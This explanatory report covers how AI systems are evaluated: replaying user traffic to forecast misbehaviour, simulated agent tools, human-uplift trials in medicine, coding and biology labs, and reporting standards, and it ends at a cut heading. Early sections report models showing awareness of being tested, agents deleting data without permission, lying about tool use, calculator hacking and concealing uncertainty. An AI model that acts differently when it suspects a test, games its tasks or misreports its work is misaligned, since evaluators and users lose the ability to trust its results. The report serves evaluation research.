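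Results for agents are less clear. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models in Codex, its coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76 per cent, but that traffic came from several other models, so Astra's higher rate may come from the model itself or from flaws in the simulation.

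Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and Sol received 73. Even if all 34 flags came from cases where Astra did not mention a test, its rate in those cases would be only 0.069 per cent, compared with 0.063 per cent overall. Astra's lower rate therefore cannot be explained by the cases where it said it suspected a test, though unstated suspicion might explain it.

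### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the date of that session, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

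They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the model simulating the tools had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, when the model had all of them. For Astra's simulation, a newer judge picked the simulated ending 42.6 per cent of the time.

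Rates of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's simulated sessions were also close to those in its real ones, which is good evidence that the simulated environment is realistic. This comparison doesn't test the forecast for a new model, and the paper reports only predictions for GPT-5.5, with no real rates to compare them with.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulated conversations to test changes to its customer-service agents. The agents' tools return invented data in the right format, so the tests do not affect customers' accounts. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, and the tests have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses them to discard bad versions, but bases its release decisions on live results with customers. Such screening can be useful even if its failure rates differ greatly from those in the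 real service, as long as it catches faults that would also occur there.

### What outsiders can check

Independent researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 of these conversations, and the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

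Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared forecast and real failure rates for five OpenAI models. The two had a correlation of 0.65, and 95 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts can therefore distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are too imprecise for most decisions about a release. Conversations that predated GPT-5.1 brought out its calculator hacking at about the real rate, so testing a new model on older conversations can reveal faults peculiar to that model.

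Estimates based on WildChat were least accurate for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. The size of that difference is uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six. Larger errors in the agent categories do make sense, since about two-thirds of WildChat's conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and few resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents.

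Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0 but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A confident answer alone gives a grader little evidence of concealed uncertainty.

An outside audit would probably be less accurate than these figures suggest. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models through OpenAI's own safety software, while an outsider would normally have only the API. The differences Wang and colleagues found between APIs and products would add to the error. Auditing the chat product itself avoids that problem, but the companies' terms of service may forbid automated browsing, and Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours.

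Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes audits, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday chats reveal a general tendency that also governs dangerous situations, or because Petri's total score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. In the second case, we would learn little from either ranking about rare and serious faults. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

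All these forecasts are compared with real rates that the company reports. Outsiders can check the date of a registered forecast, but they cannot verify what happened after release unless the company lets an auditor see the data.

### Rare harms

Even a perfect simulation can reveal only the failures that occur in its sample. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They could expect to find only those occurring at least once in about 35,000 replies, assuming that their auditing software catches anything that appears ten times. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring behaviours at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. ChatGPT's users send billions of messages a day, so a failure that affected one message in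 ten million would occur hundreds of times daily.

One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations is about a certain poison, and the system fails in one in 1,000 of those and nowhere else. A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no failures. A sample of 10,000 conversations about the poison should contain about ten failures, and dividing that failure rate by 10,000 gives the rate for all traffic. This works only if someone already suspects that conversations about the poison are risky.

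Adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, are a way to find such subjects. They also remain necessary because old conversations contain only what people asked of an old model. If a new model can break into well-protected computer systems and its predecessor could not, attackers will make requests that don't appear in those conversations, and testers have to think of those requests first.

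## Do high scores mean that people do better with the system?

Even an accurate forecast of what a chatbot will write doesn't show whether its users will be better off. Users decide what to ask, how much of the reply to believe and what to do next, and any of these decisions can keep them from getting or using a right answer. How well a system performs alone is therefore a different measure from how well people perform with it.

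Suppose people consult a chatbot about a question that has a right answer. Let $g$ be the chance that the chatbot gives that answer during the conversation, $a$ the chance that the person then adopts it, and $b$ the chance that the person is right when the chatbot has not given it. The share of people who end up right is

$$h = ga + (1-g)b$$

A benchmark estimates, at best, how often a chatbot answers correctly, and usually under easy conditions, because whoever wrote the question has already included the relevant facts. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that users end up right in 50 per cent of cases when its answer is correct and 20 per cent when it is wrong. Only 47 per cent of users then end up right overall. Whether the chatbot helped them depends on how many similar people would be right without it. If 50 per cent would be, a chatbot that scores 90 has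 left its users slightly worse off.

A randomised trial compares how well people do with the system and without it. Researchers assign people to the two groups by chance, so any difference in results larger than chance would produce is due to the system.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five options, which ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

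Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
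|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

With each of the three models, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate somewhat under half. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which they did in about 43 per cent of all answers.

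The table shows that some information was lost in the conversations between participants and models. On average the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when they read the whole scenario, but in only 69 per cent of their conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary details. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

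Participants also left relevant conditions that the chatbot had suggested out of their final answers. Even if every correct answer had come from the chatbot, they would have adopted a relevant suggestion only about half the time (34.5 out of 69). They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions that the models mentioned, 34.0 per cent were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7 per cent of those that participants then wrote down.

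Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. The models usually passed a test of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues then had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people, and their success on a scenario was unrelated to people's success on it. Their choices of action also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

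The gap between 95 and 34.5 per cent overstates what users lost in practice, because it measures only how often the condition was named correctly. The models alone picked the best course of action only 56 per cent of the time, so a user who always followed their advice would have gained about 13 percentage points. The participants were also healthy people reading about common conditions, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly.

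### Microsoft's simulated cases

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 reached a much more favourable result for AI, but it addressed a different question. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the study's benchmark, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. A physician or an AI starts with a short summary and requests further details or tests. A "gatekeeper" model reveals findings only on request. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model imitate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests.

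According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of difficult cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Park Jeong-min (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that physicians without references got only 22 per cent of the difficult cases right. Letting physicians look things up therefore reduced the AI's advantage from 3.8 times their score to 2.3 times. Park also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the comparison left out the specialists or teams to whom hospitals refer such cases.

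This is a more demanding test than an exam, because the AI has to work out what to ask. But the gatekeeper answers from a complete written record, whereas a patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. The result is evidence that the AI diagnoses such written cases better than generalists working alone. It does not show that physicians would do better with the AI, because the study tested them separately. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model only slightly outperformed physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

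The simulation also did not measure what happens to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A trial there could compare patients' outcomes with and without the system.

### Software developers with and without AI

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran its first trial with software developers from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use AI. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were useless in general, even though models had completed tasks that take people an hour or two in its own tests.

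METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
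| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial seems to show that AI had begun to save time, but both confidence intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues also consider the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

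Holding back such tasks hides the largest savings. Suppose AI saves 4 per cent of the time on submitted tasks and would save 50 per cent on a fifth of the developers' work that they keep out of the trial. The saving on all their work is then

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 50 = 13.2 \text{ per cent}$$

or more than three times the measured figure. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long each task had taken, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Becker and colleagues think that the true saving was probably larger than they measured, but they call their data very weak evidence of its size.

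A newer design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave all participants the same task of making a model-training program run faster. Each was randomly assigned either the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task is set, participants can't hold back the work that suits AI best. But this design measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not over having no AI, and the pilot used only one task.

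### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Developers may have gained less than scores suggested because code that passes automatic tests can still need more work. METR (2026) checked this by asking four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68 per cent of those, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68.

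After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

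| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The large gap between the columns is much better established than the differences within the right-hand column. METR found only weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and that evidence largely disappeared when METR excluded GPT-5, which had not been the leading model on the benchmark.

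OpenAI's audit had found that the same benchmark also has the opposite fault, tests that reject correct code. OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. METR found this fault in only one of the 27 tasks it examined, but even if those tasks were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

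The review does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments from a reviewer. The newest model in the study also dates from September 2025.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million work events at 718 companies. They compared changes at companies that had just adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same period at companies that had not. The tools made coding more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less than coding productivity did. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed revision. Companies did not adopt the tools at random times, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a trial. But it includes the time spent on review, which a trial of individual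 developers can miss because the reviewer is often somebody else.

### Novices in a laboratory

Scores on written biology tests have raised fears that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to one of the researchers who ran a trial of AI help for novices (METR, 2026). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the eight-week trial, held in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together represent the steps for building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models of the time.

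About four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

The AI group did better on 16 of 17 parts of the work, which suggests some benefit, but these results are not independent because the same people did every part. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most novices into capable virologists, but a smaller effect that would still matter for safety remains possible. It also provides little evidence about how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

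The results were very different on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems that needed only a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them, as in the medical trial. AI clearly helped people when the task was to produce an answer, whereas in the laboratory they also had to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something had gone wrong.

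Trials like this can affect how people judge a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of the chance of an outbreak caused by people moved closer together after they saw the laboratory results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also said they would expect such an outbreak to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

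### Do trials go out of date too quickly?

The strongest practical complaint about these trials is that the models improve while researchers are still collecting data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. After $t$ months, they have grown by a factor of

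$$2^{t/3.6}$$

At that rate, horizons grow by over 40 per cent during an eight-week trial and more than triple in the six months it took to publish the laboratory trial. The medical trial finished collecting data in October 2024 and came out in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Its finding that chatbots did not help the public applies to the models of 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

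Higher scores don't measure how much more users benefit, however. In the medical trial, participants adopted at most about half of the relevant suggestions. If that share stayed the same and a model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, only about 50 per cent of its users would identify one, close to the control group's rate. A newer model may also ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly, which would raise the share, but exam scores don't measure those skills. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users will do better too.

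Scores may still predict whether people's results get better or worse. As benchmark scores rose, the developers who returned for METR's second trial went from losing time with AI to apparently saving it. Participants in the fixed-task pilot got more done with the newer model. In the code review, both time horizons increased from the oldest model to the newest.

The evidence that people do better with the higher-scoring model is much weaker when models have similar scores. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude 4 Opus by the automatic tests but a shorter one by the maintainers' decisions. In the medical trial, Command R+ was the least likely of the three models to name a relevant condition when working alone and the most likely to mention one in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. A large rise in scores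 is therefore a reasonable sign that users will benefit more than before, but a lead of a few points is not a good reason to expect people to do better with one model than another.

### What each method can show

Only a comparison with people who lack the system can show whether having it helps or harms people. In the medical trial, the control group did better at naming conditions than people with a knowledgeable chatbot. Scores for the chatbot alone could not have revealed this. But a trial's result depends on who takes part and what the control group is allowed to use. An ineffective chatbot would look helpful if the control group had no internet access.

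Benchmarks can help explain a trial's result. When people using a chatbot fail at a task, the trial alone may not show whether the chatbot lacked the necessary knowledge or the people did not obtain it or use it. In the medical trial, the models could name the conditions when given the full scenarios, so Bean and colleagues could trace most of the failure to the conversations. Benchmarks can also test dozens of models on thousands of questions, including some about emergencies too rare or dangerous to stage with volunteers.

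Repeated tests of a model alone can reveal how badly it sometimes fails, but not whether users would notice. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex 5.2 to write the same data-analysis program 20 times. Three programs did not run. Five more produced typical errors of at least three standard deviations of the outcome, and in two of those five the errors exceeded 100 billion standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Any analyst would spot a program that crashes or an estimate in the billions and could run the model again, so people working with the model might do better than its average suggests. An estimate that is wrong by a believable amount is more dangerous, and only a study of people using the program would show how often they accept such an estimate.

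The person matters less when a system works unattended. If a company lets an agent change code without review, a realistic test of the agent alone is the right measure, because the company gets the agent's results unchanged. If employees review each change, the company also needs to know how long the reviews take and how many faults the reviewers miss.

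## What should a study report?

A company can use a published test to predict how an agent will perform in its own offices only if the researchers say which system they ran, through what software and on which tasks. Researchers and governments have written several standards for such reports. Most list things to disclose, and a few also require evidence, for example that a test measures what it is named for. Such evidence matters because a study can disclose every detail and still not support its conclusion.

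### The main standards

Bean and colleagues followed their review of 445 benchmarks with eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Lin's six-stage workflow for psychology gives the minimum to report and the most common failure at each stage. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what authors "must" do from what they "should" do. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) covers studies in which a model scores other outputs. Health researchers have TRIPOD-LLM for medical prediction studies and MI-CLEAR-LLM for studies of models' accuracy in healthcare.

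AI companies also publish reports on their own safety tests, and STREAM is a standard for those reports. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. Reed and two co-authors (2025) used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that fuller reports would let more outside experts suggest improvements to the tests.

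Governments have mostly written guidance for the people who run tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance that NIST, the American standards agency, published in January 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft with advice for independent evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments and government bodies, published it in July. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is for companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

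| Standard | Written for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Makers of benchmarks | Define the construct, measure nothing else, choose representative items, state the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors, justify validity |
| Lin | Psychologists who use or study models | State the type of claim, supply the evidence that type needs, and keep conclusions within the conditions tested |
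| Baltes and colleagues | Software engineering researchers | Report the model's role, version, settings, prompts and logs; use suitable baselines, including an open model; check outputs against human judgement; state limitations |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Anyone using a model as a judge | Answer 45 questions on the context, the criteria, the prompts and models tried, the final set-up and the judge's own validity |
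| TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM | Health researchers | Disclose a fixed list of details about the model and the study |
| STREAM | AI companies | Give outsiders the information they need to review a test |
| NIST | Staff who run automated benchmarks | Define the objective, choose benchmarks to fit it, run them, then analyse and report the results |
| International Network | Independent evaluators | Define the construct, record every change to the prompt, check automatic scoring against human judgement |
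| EU code | Developers of the most powerful models | Ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

None of these standards is binding in itself, but the EU's AI Act is. Article 55(1) of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Following the code is a voluntary way to meet that duty. CSET says regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, but the code itself, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement planned to start a year later.

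These duties apply to companies that provide models, not to academics who have someone else's model play the prisoner's dilemma. Academics follow their publishers' rules. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, requires authors to describe in the methods section any AI they used in the research itself, as Baltes and colleagues note.

The official documents also leave gaps where machine-behaviour studies most need guidance. The EU code defines rigour by three qualities, which do not include construct validity. It suggests that a company can show external validity by documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from real use. This documentation is useful, but it does not show that the results hold in real use. The International Network asks for construct validity, but it does not cover the interpretation of results or any tests of how a model is inclined to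 behave. That excludes most questionnaires, games and staged scenarios. It also leaves out trials of how much AI helps people, for which it refers readers to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025).

### What to report, and the error each item prevents

A study should report the **model snapshot and dates**, because without them nobody can tell whether a failed replication contradicts the original finding or tested a different model. Baltes and colleagues want the paper itself, not a supplement, to state the version, the date and every setting the researchers chose. They also recommend listing default settings, because companies change them. Some providers return a "fingerprint" with each reply, a code that identifies the configuration that produced it. Researchers can use it to detect a change in configuration but not to restore the old one.

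A study should report whether it tested the model through an API or a particular product, because naming the model alone isn't enough. ChatGPT and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot can run on the same model and still give quite different answers, because Copilot adds material from the user's project. Lin advises researchers to test reliability through an API, which is suitable for studying a fixed version of a model but not for supporting claims about a product.

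A study should report its full prompts so that readers can see whether the researchers told the model what to do. Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report every prompt, and the rules for assembling any prompts that software generates. They contrast this with guidelines by Navarro and colleagues for research on human-computer interaction, which let authors leave out prompts that are not central to their claims. The stricter rule suits machine-behaviour studies better, because the prompt sets the conditions of the experiment.

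**Number of runs.** Researchers who stop when the result looks good will overstate it. Lin suggests fixing a target for precision in advance, such as running a questionnaire until the 95 per cent interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. That takes about 96 runs if scores have a standard deviation of 1, and about 9 if the standard deviation is 0.3. Researchers should also check that their software does not reuse stored replies when a prompt is repeated. If it does, a hundred runs may contain only one answer, and the model will look perfectly consistent.

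**Prompt variants.** A full list of the prompts tried helps readers spot a result that came from trying prompts until one worked. The International Network asks evaluators to record what they changed in each version, why, and how the results changed. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask researchers to report what made them stop adjusting the prompts. Preregistration makes these records easier to trust if the paper links to the registered plan and lists every departure from it. The paper should also state whether the researchers had collected any outputs before registering.

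When a study compares several models, using the same prompt for all of them keeps the conditions equal, but the wording may suit one model and handicap another. Writing a separate prompt for each model gives a better idea of what each can do, but differences in the results may then come from the effort spent on the prompts. The International Network accepts either approach, depending on the purpose, so a study has to report which it used.

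A study should report its rule for choosing tasks. If researchers try ten games and write up only the three with clear results, their selection determines the finding. A stated rule, such as "every two-player game in these four textbooks", lets readers see what the games represent and what the researchers left out.

**Uncertainty over items.** Suppose a model plays 20 versions of a game 50 times each and cooperates in 70 per cent of the 1,000 plays. Treating every play as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 67 to 73 per cent. But plays of the same version resemble each other, and Lin asks researchers to report how much, as an intraclass correlation $\rho$. This is the share of the total variation that lies between versions. With $G$ versions and $m$ plays of each, the data are worth about

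$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Gm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent plays. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 plays are worth about 39, and the interval widens to between 56 and 84 per cent.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the performance of each AI system. These models separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, so readers can see whether more questions or more runs would reduce uncertainty. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

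A study should test whether the model recognises the experiment, because a model that does may be repeating a published answer. The study can report how often the model names the experiment when shown the prompts, and whether it still answers correctly after a change that makes the well-known answer wrong. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could track a character's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when the story put an object on a box instead of in it.

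**Human comparison.** A study that calls a model "more cooperative than people" should specify which people, and whether they had the same instructions and stakes as the model. For questionnaires, Lin also requires evidence that the scale works the same way for people and models. Without that evidence, a difference between their average scores may reflect only response bias.

**Population and setting.** A study should report which systems it tested and in what setting, so that a result about one system isn't taken as a claim about AI in general. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, begins with the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform. Even a narrow result may not transfer to another model. In a comparison that Lin cites, no family of models was consistently best across 11 text-sorting tasks.

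The name of a construct can also widen a study's claim. Lin recommends naming the observed behaviour, for instance "response-organisation tendency" instead of "conscientiousness". A label such as "conscientiousness-analogous" needs an argument that the behaviour is related to the human trait, and "conscientiousness" itself needs proof that the measures are equivalent. In Lin's worked example, "LLM selfhood" becomes "self-referential response consistency", which is awkward but does not imply that the model has a self.

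### An abstract, before and after

Here is an invented abstract for the study with 20 versions of a game:

> We gave ChatGPT 1,000 social dilemmas to test whether AI agents will deal fairly with people. It cooperated in 70 per cent of them (95 per cent interval 67 to 73), far more often than humans do, and the result was robust to changes in wording. ChatGPT has a stable cooperative personality, and businesses can trust AI agents to negotiate fairly on their behalf.

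The same data support this version:

> We measured how often the snapshot model-x-2026-08-14 cooperated in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. We took 20 payoff tables from economics textbooks and ran each 50 times through the developer's API on 5–7 October 2026, at temperature 1. The model cooperated in 70 per cent of plays (95 per cent interval 56 to 84, computed over tables). We had piloted six wordings and chosen the one that produced the most cooperation; the lowest rate in the pilot was 41 per cent. When we asked the model what the prompts described, it named the game for 19 of the 20 tables. We did not preregister the study, and we did not test human players, negotiations or deployed products.

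| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" becomes a dated snapshot and an API | The researchers never used the chat product, which adds software and instructions of its own |
| "1,000 social dilemmas" becomes 20 payoff tables, run 50 times each | The plays were repeats of a single kind of game |
| The interval widens | The first interval treated repeated plays of one table as independent |
| "Robust to changes in wording" becomes an account of six wordings | The researchers had compared only the two wordings with the highest rates |
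| The comparison with humans goes | The human figure came from students who had played with other payoffs, for money |
| The model's recognition of the game comes in | Its choices may reflect published discussions of the prisoner's dilemma |
| "Stable cooperative personality" becomes "cooperated" | One game over three days can't show a lasting trait |
| The advice to businesses goes | Nobody in the game makes an offer, hides a price or acts for a client |

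The new abstract makes narrower claims, but it reports that the model's cooperation depended heavily on wording, which the old abstract left out. A researcher could follow up on this result by running all six versions on every table.

### Do researchers follow the standards?

Practice has been poor. Angermeir and colleagues audited 85 papers on language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, according to Baltes and colleagues. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code or data. Only five of these had material complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the published results. Evertz and colleagues audited 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall specific to language models, and their authors had discussed only 15.7 per cent of the pitfalls found.

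Both audits cover papers published before the guidelines, so they show that a standard is needed but not whether one works. A direct test would require a checklist at some journals but not at similar ones, then compare the papers they publish. It should also count how many conclusions go beyond the evidence, because authors might complete the checklist without changing the claims in their abstracts.

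AI companies' announcements give some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed a problem with a benchmark and still published their scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a SWE-bench Pro score with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic put a similar footnote in its release of Claude Opus 4.7.

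### The audit-trail proposal

Ganhotra's remedy is a rule for anyone who publishes rankings: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany every score and include:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions omit
- the checks for leaked answers
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, where there is one

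OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show what such a trail would add. The company published its estimate that about 30 per cent of Pro's public tasks were broken but did not list them, so nobody else can recalculate the scores with those tasks removed. With a list, any reader could do so in minutes and might find that two models with similar total scores differ on the sound tasks.

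Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on an internal programming test, up from 68.5 for GPT-5.4. It didn't describe what was in the test or how anyone had checked it, so outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better programming.

Nothing enforces the proposal. Companies that benefit from a high score have little reason to publish a lower one beside it unless buyers, journals or leaderboard hosts refuse scores without a trail. Buyers may have the most influence. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

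### Cost, box-ticking, secrecy and leaks

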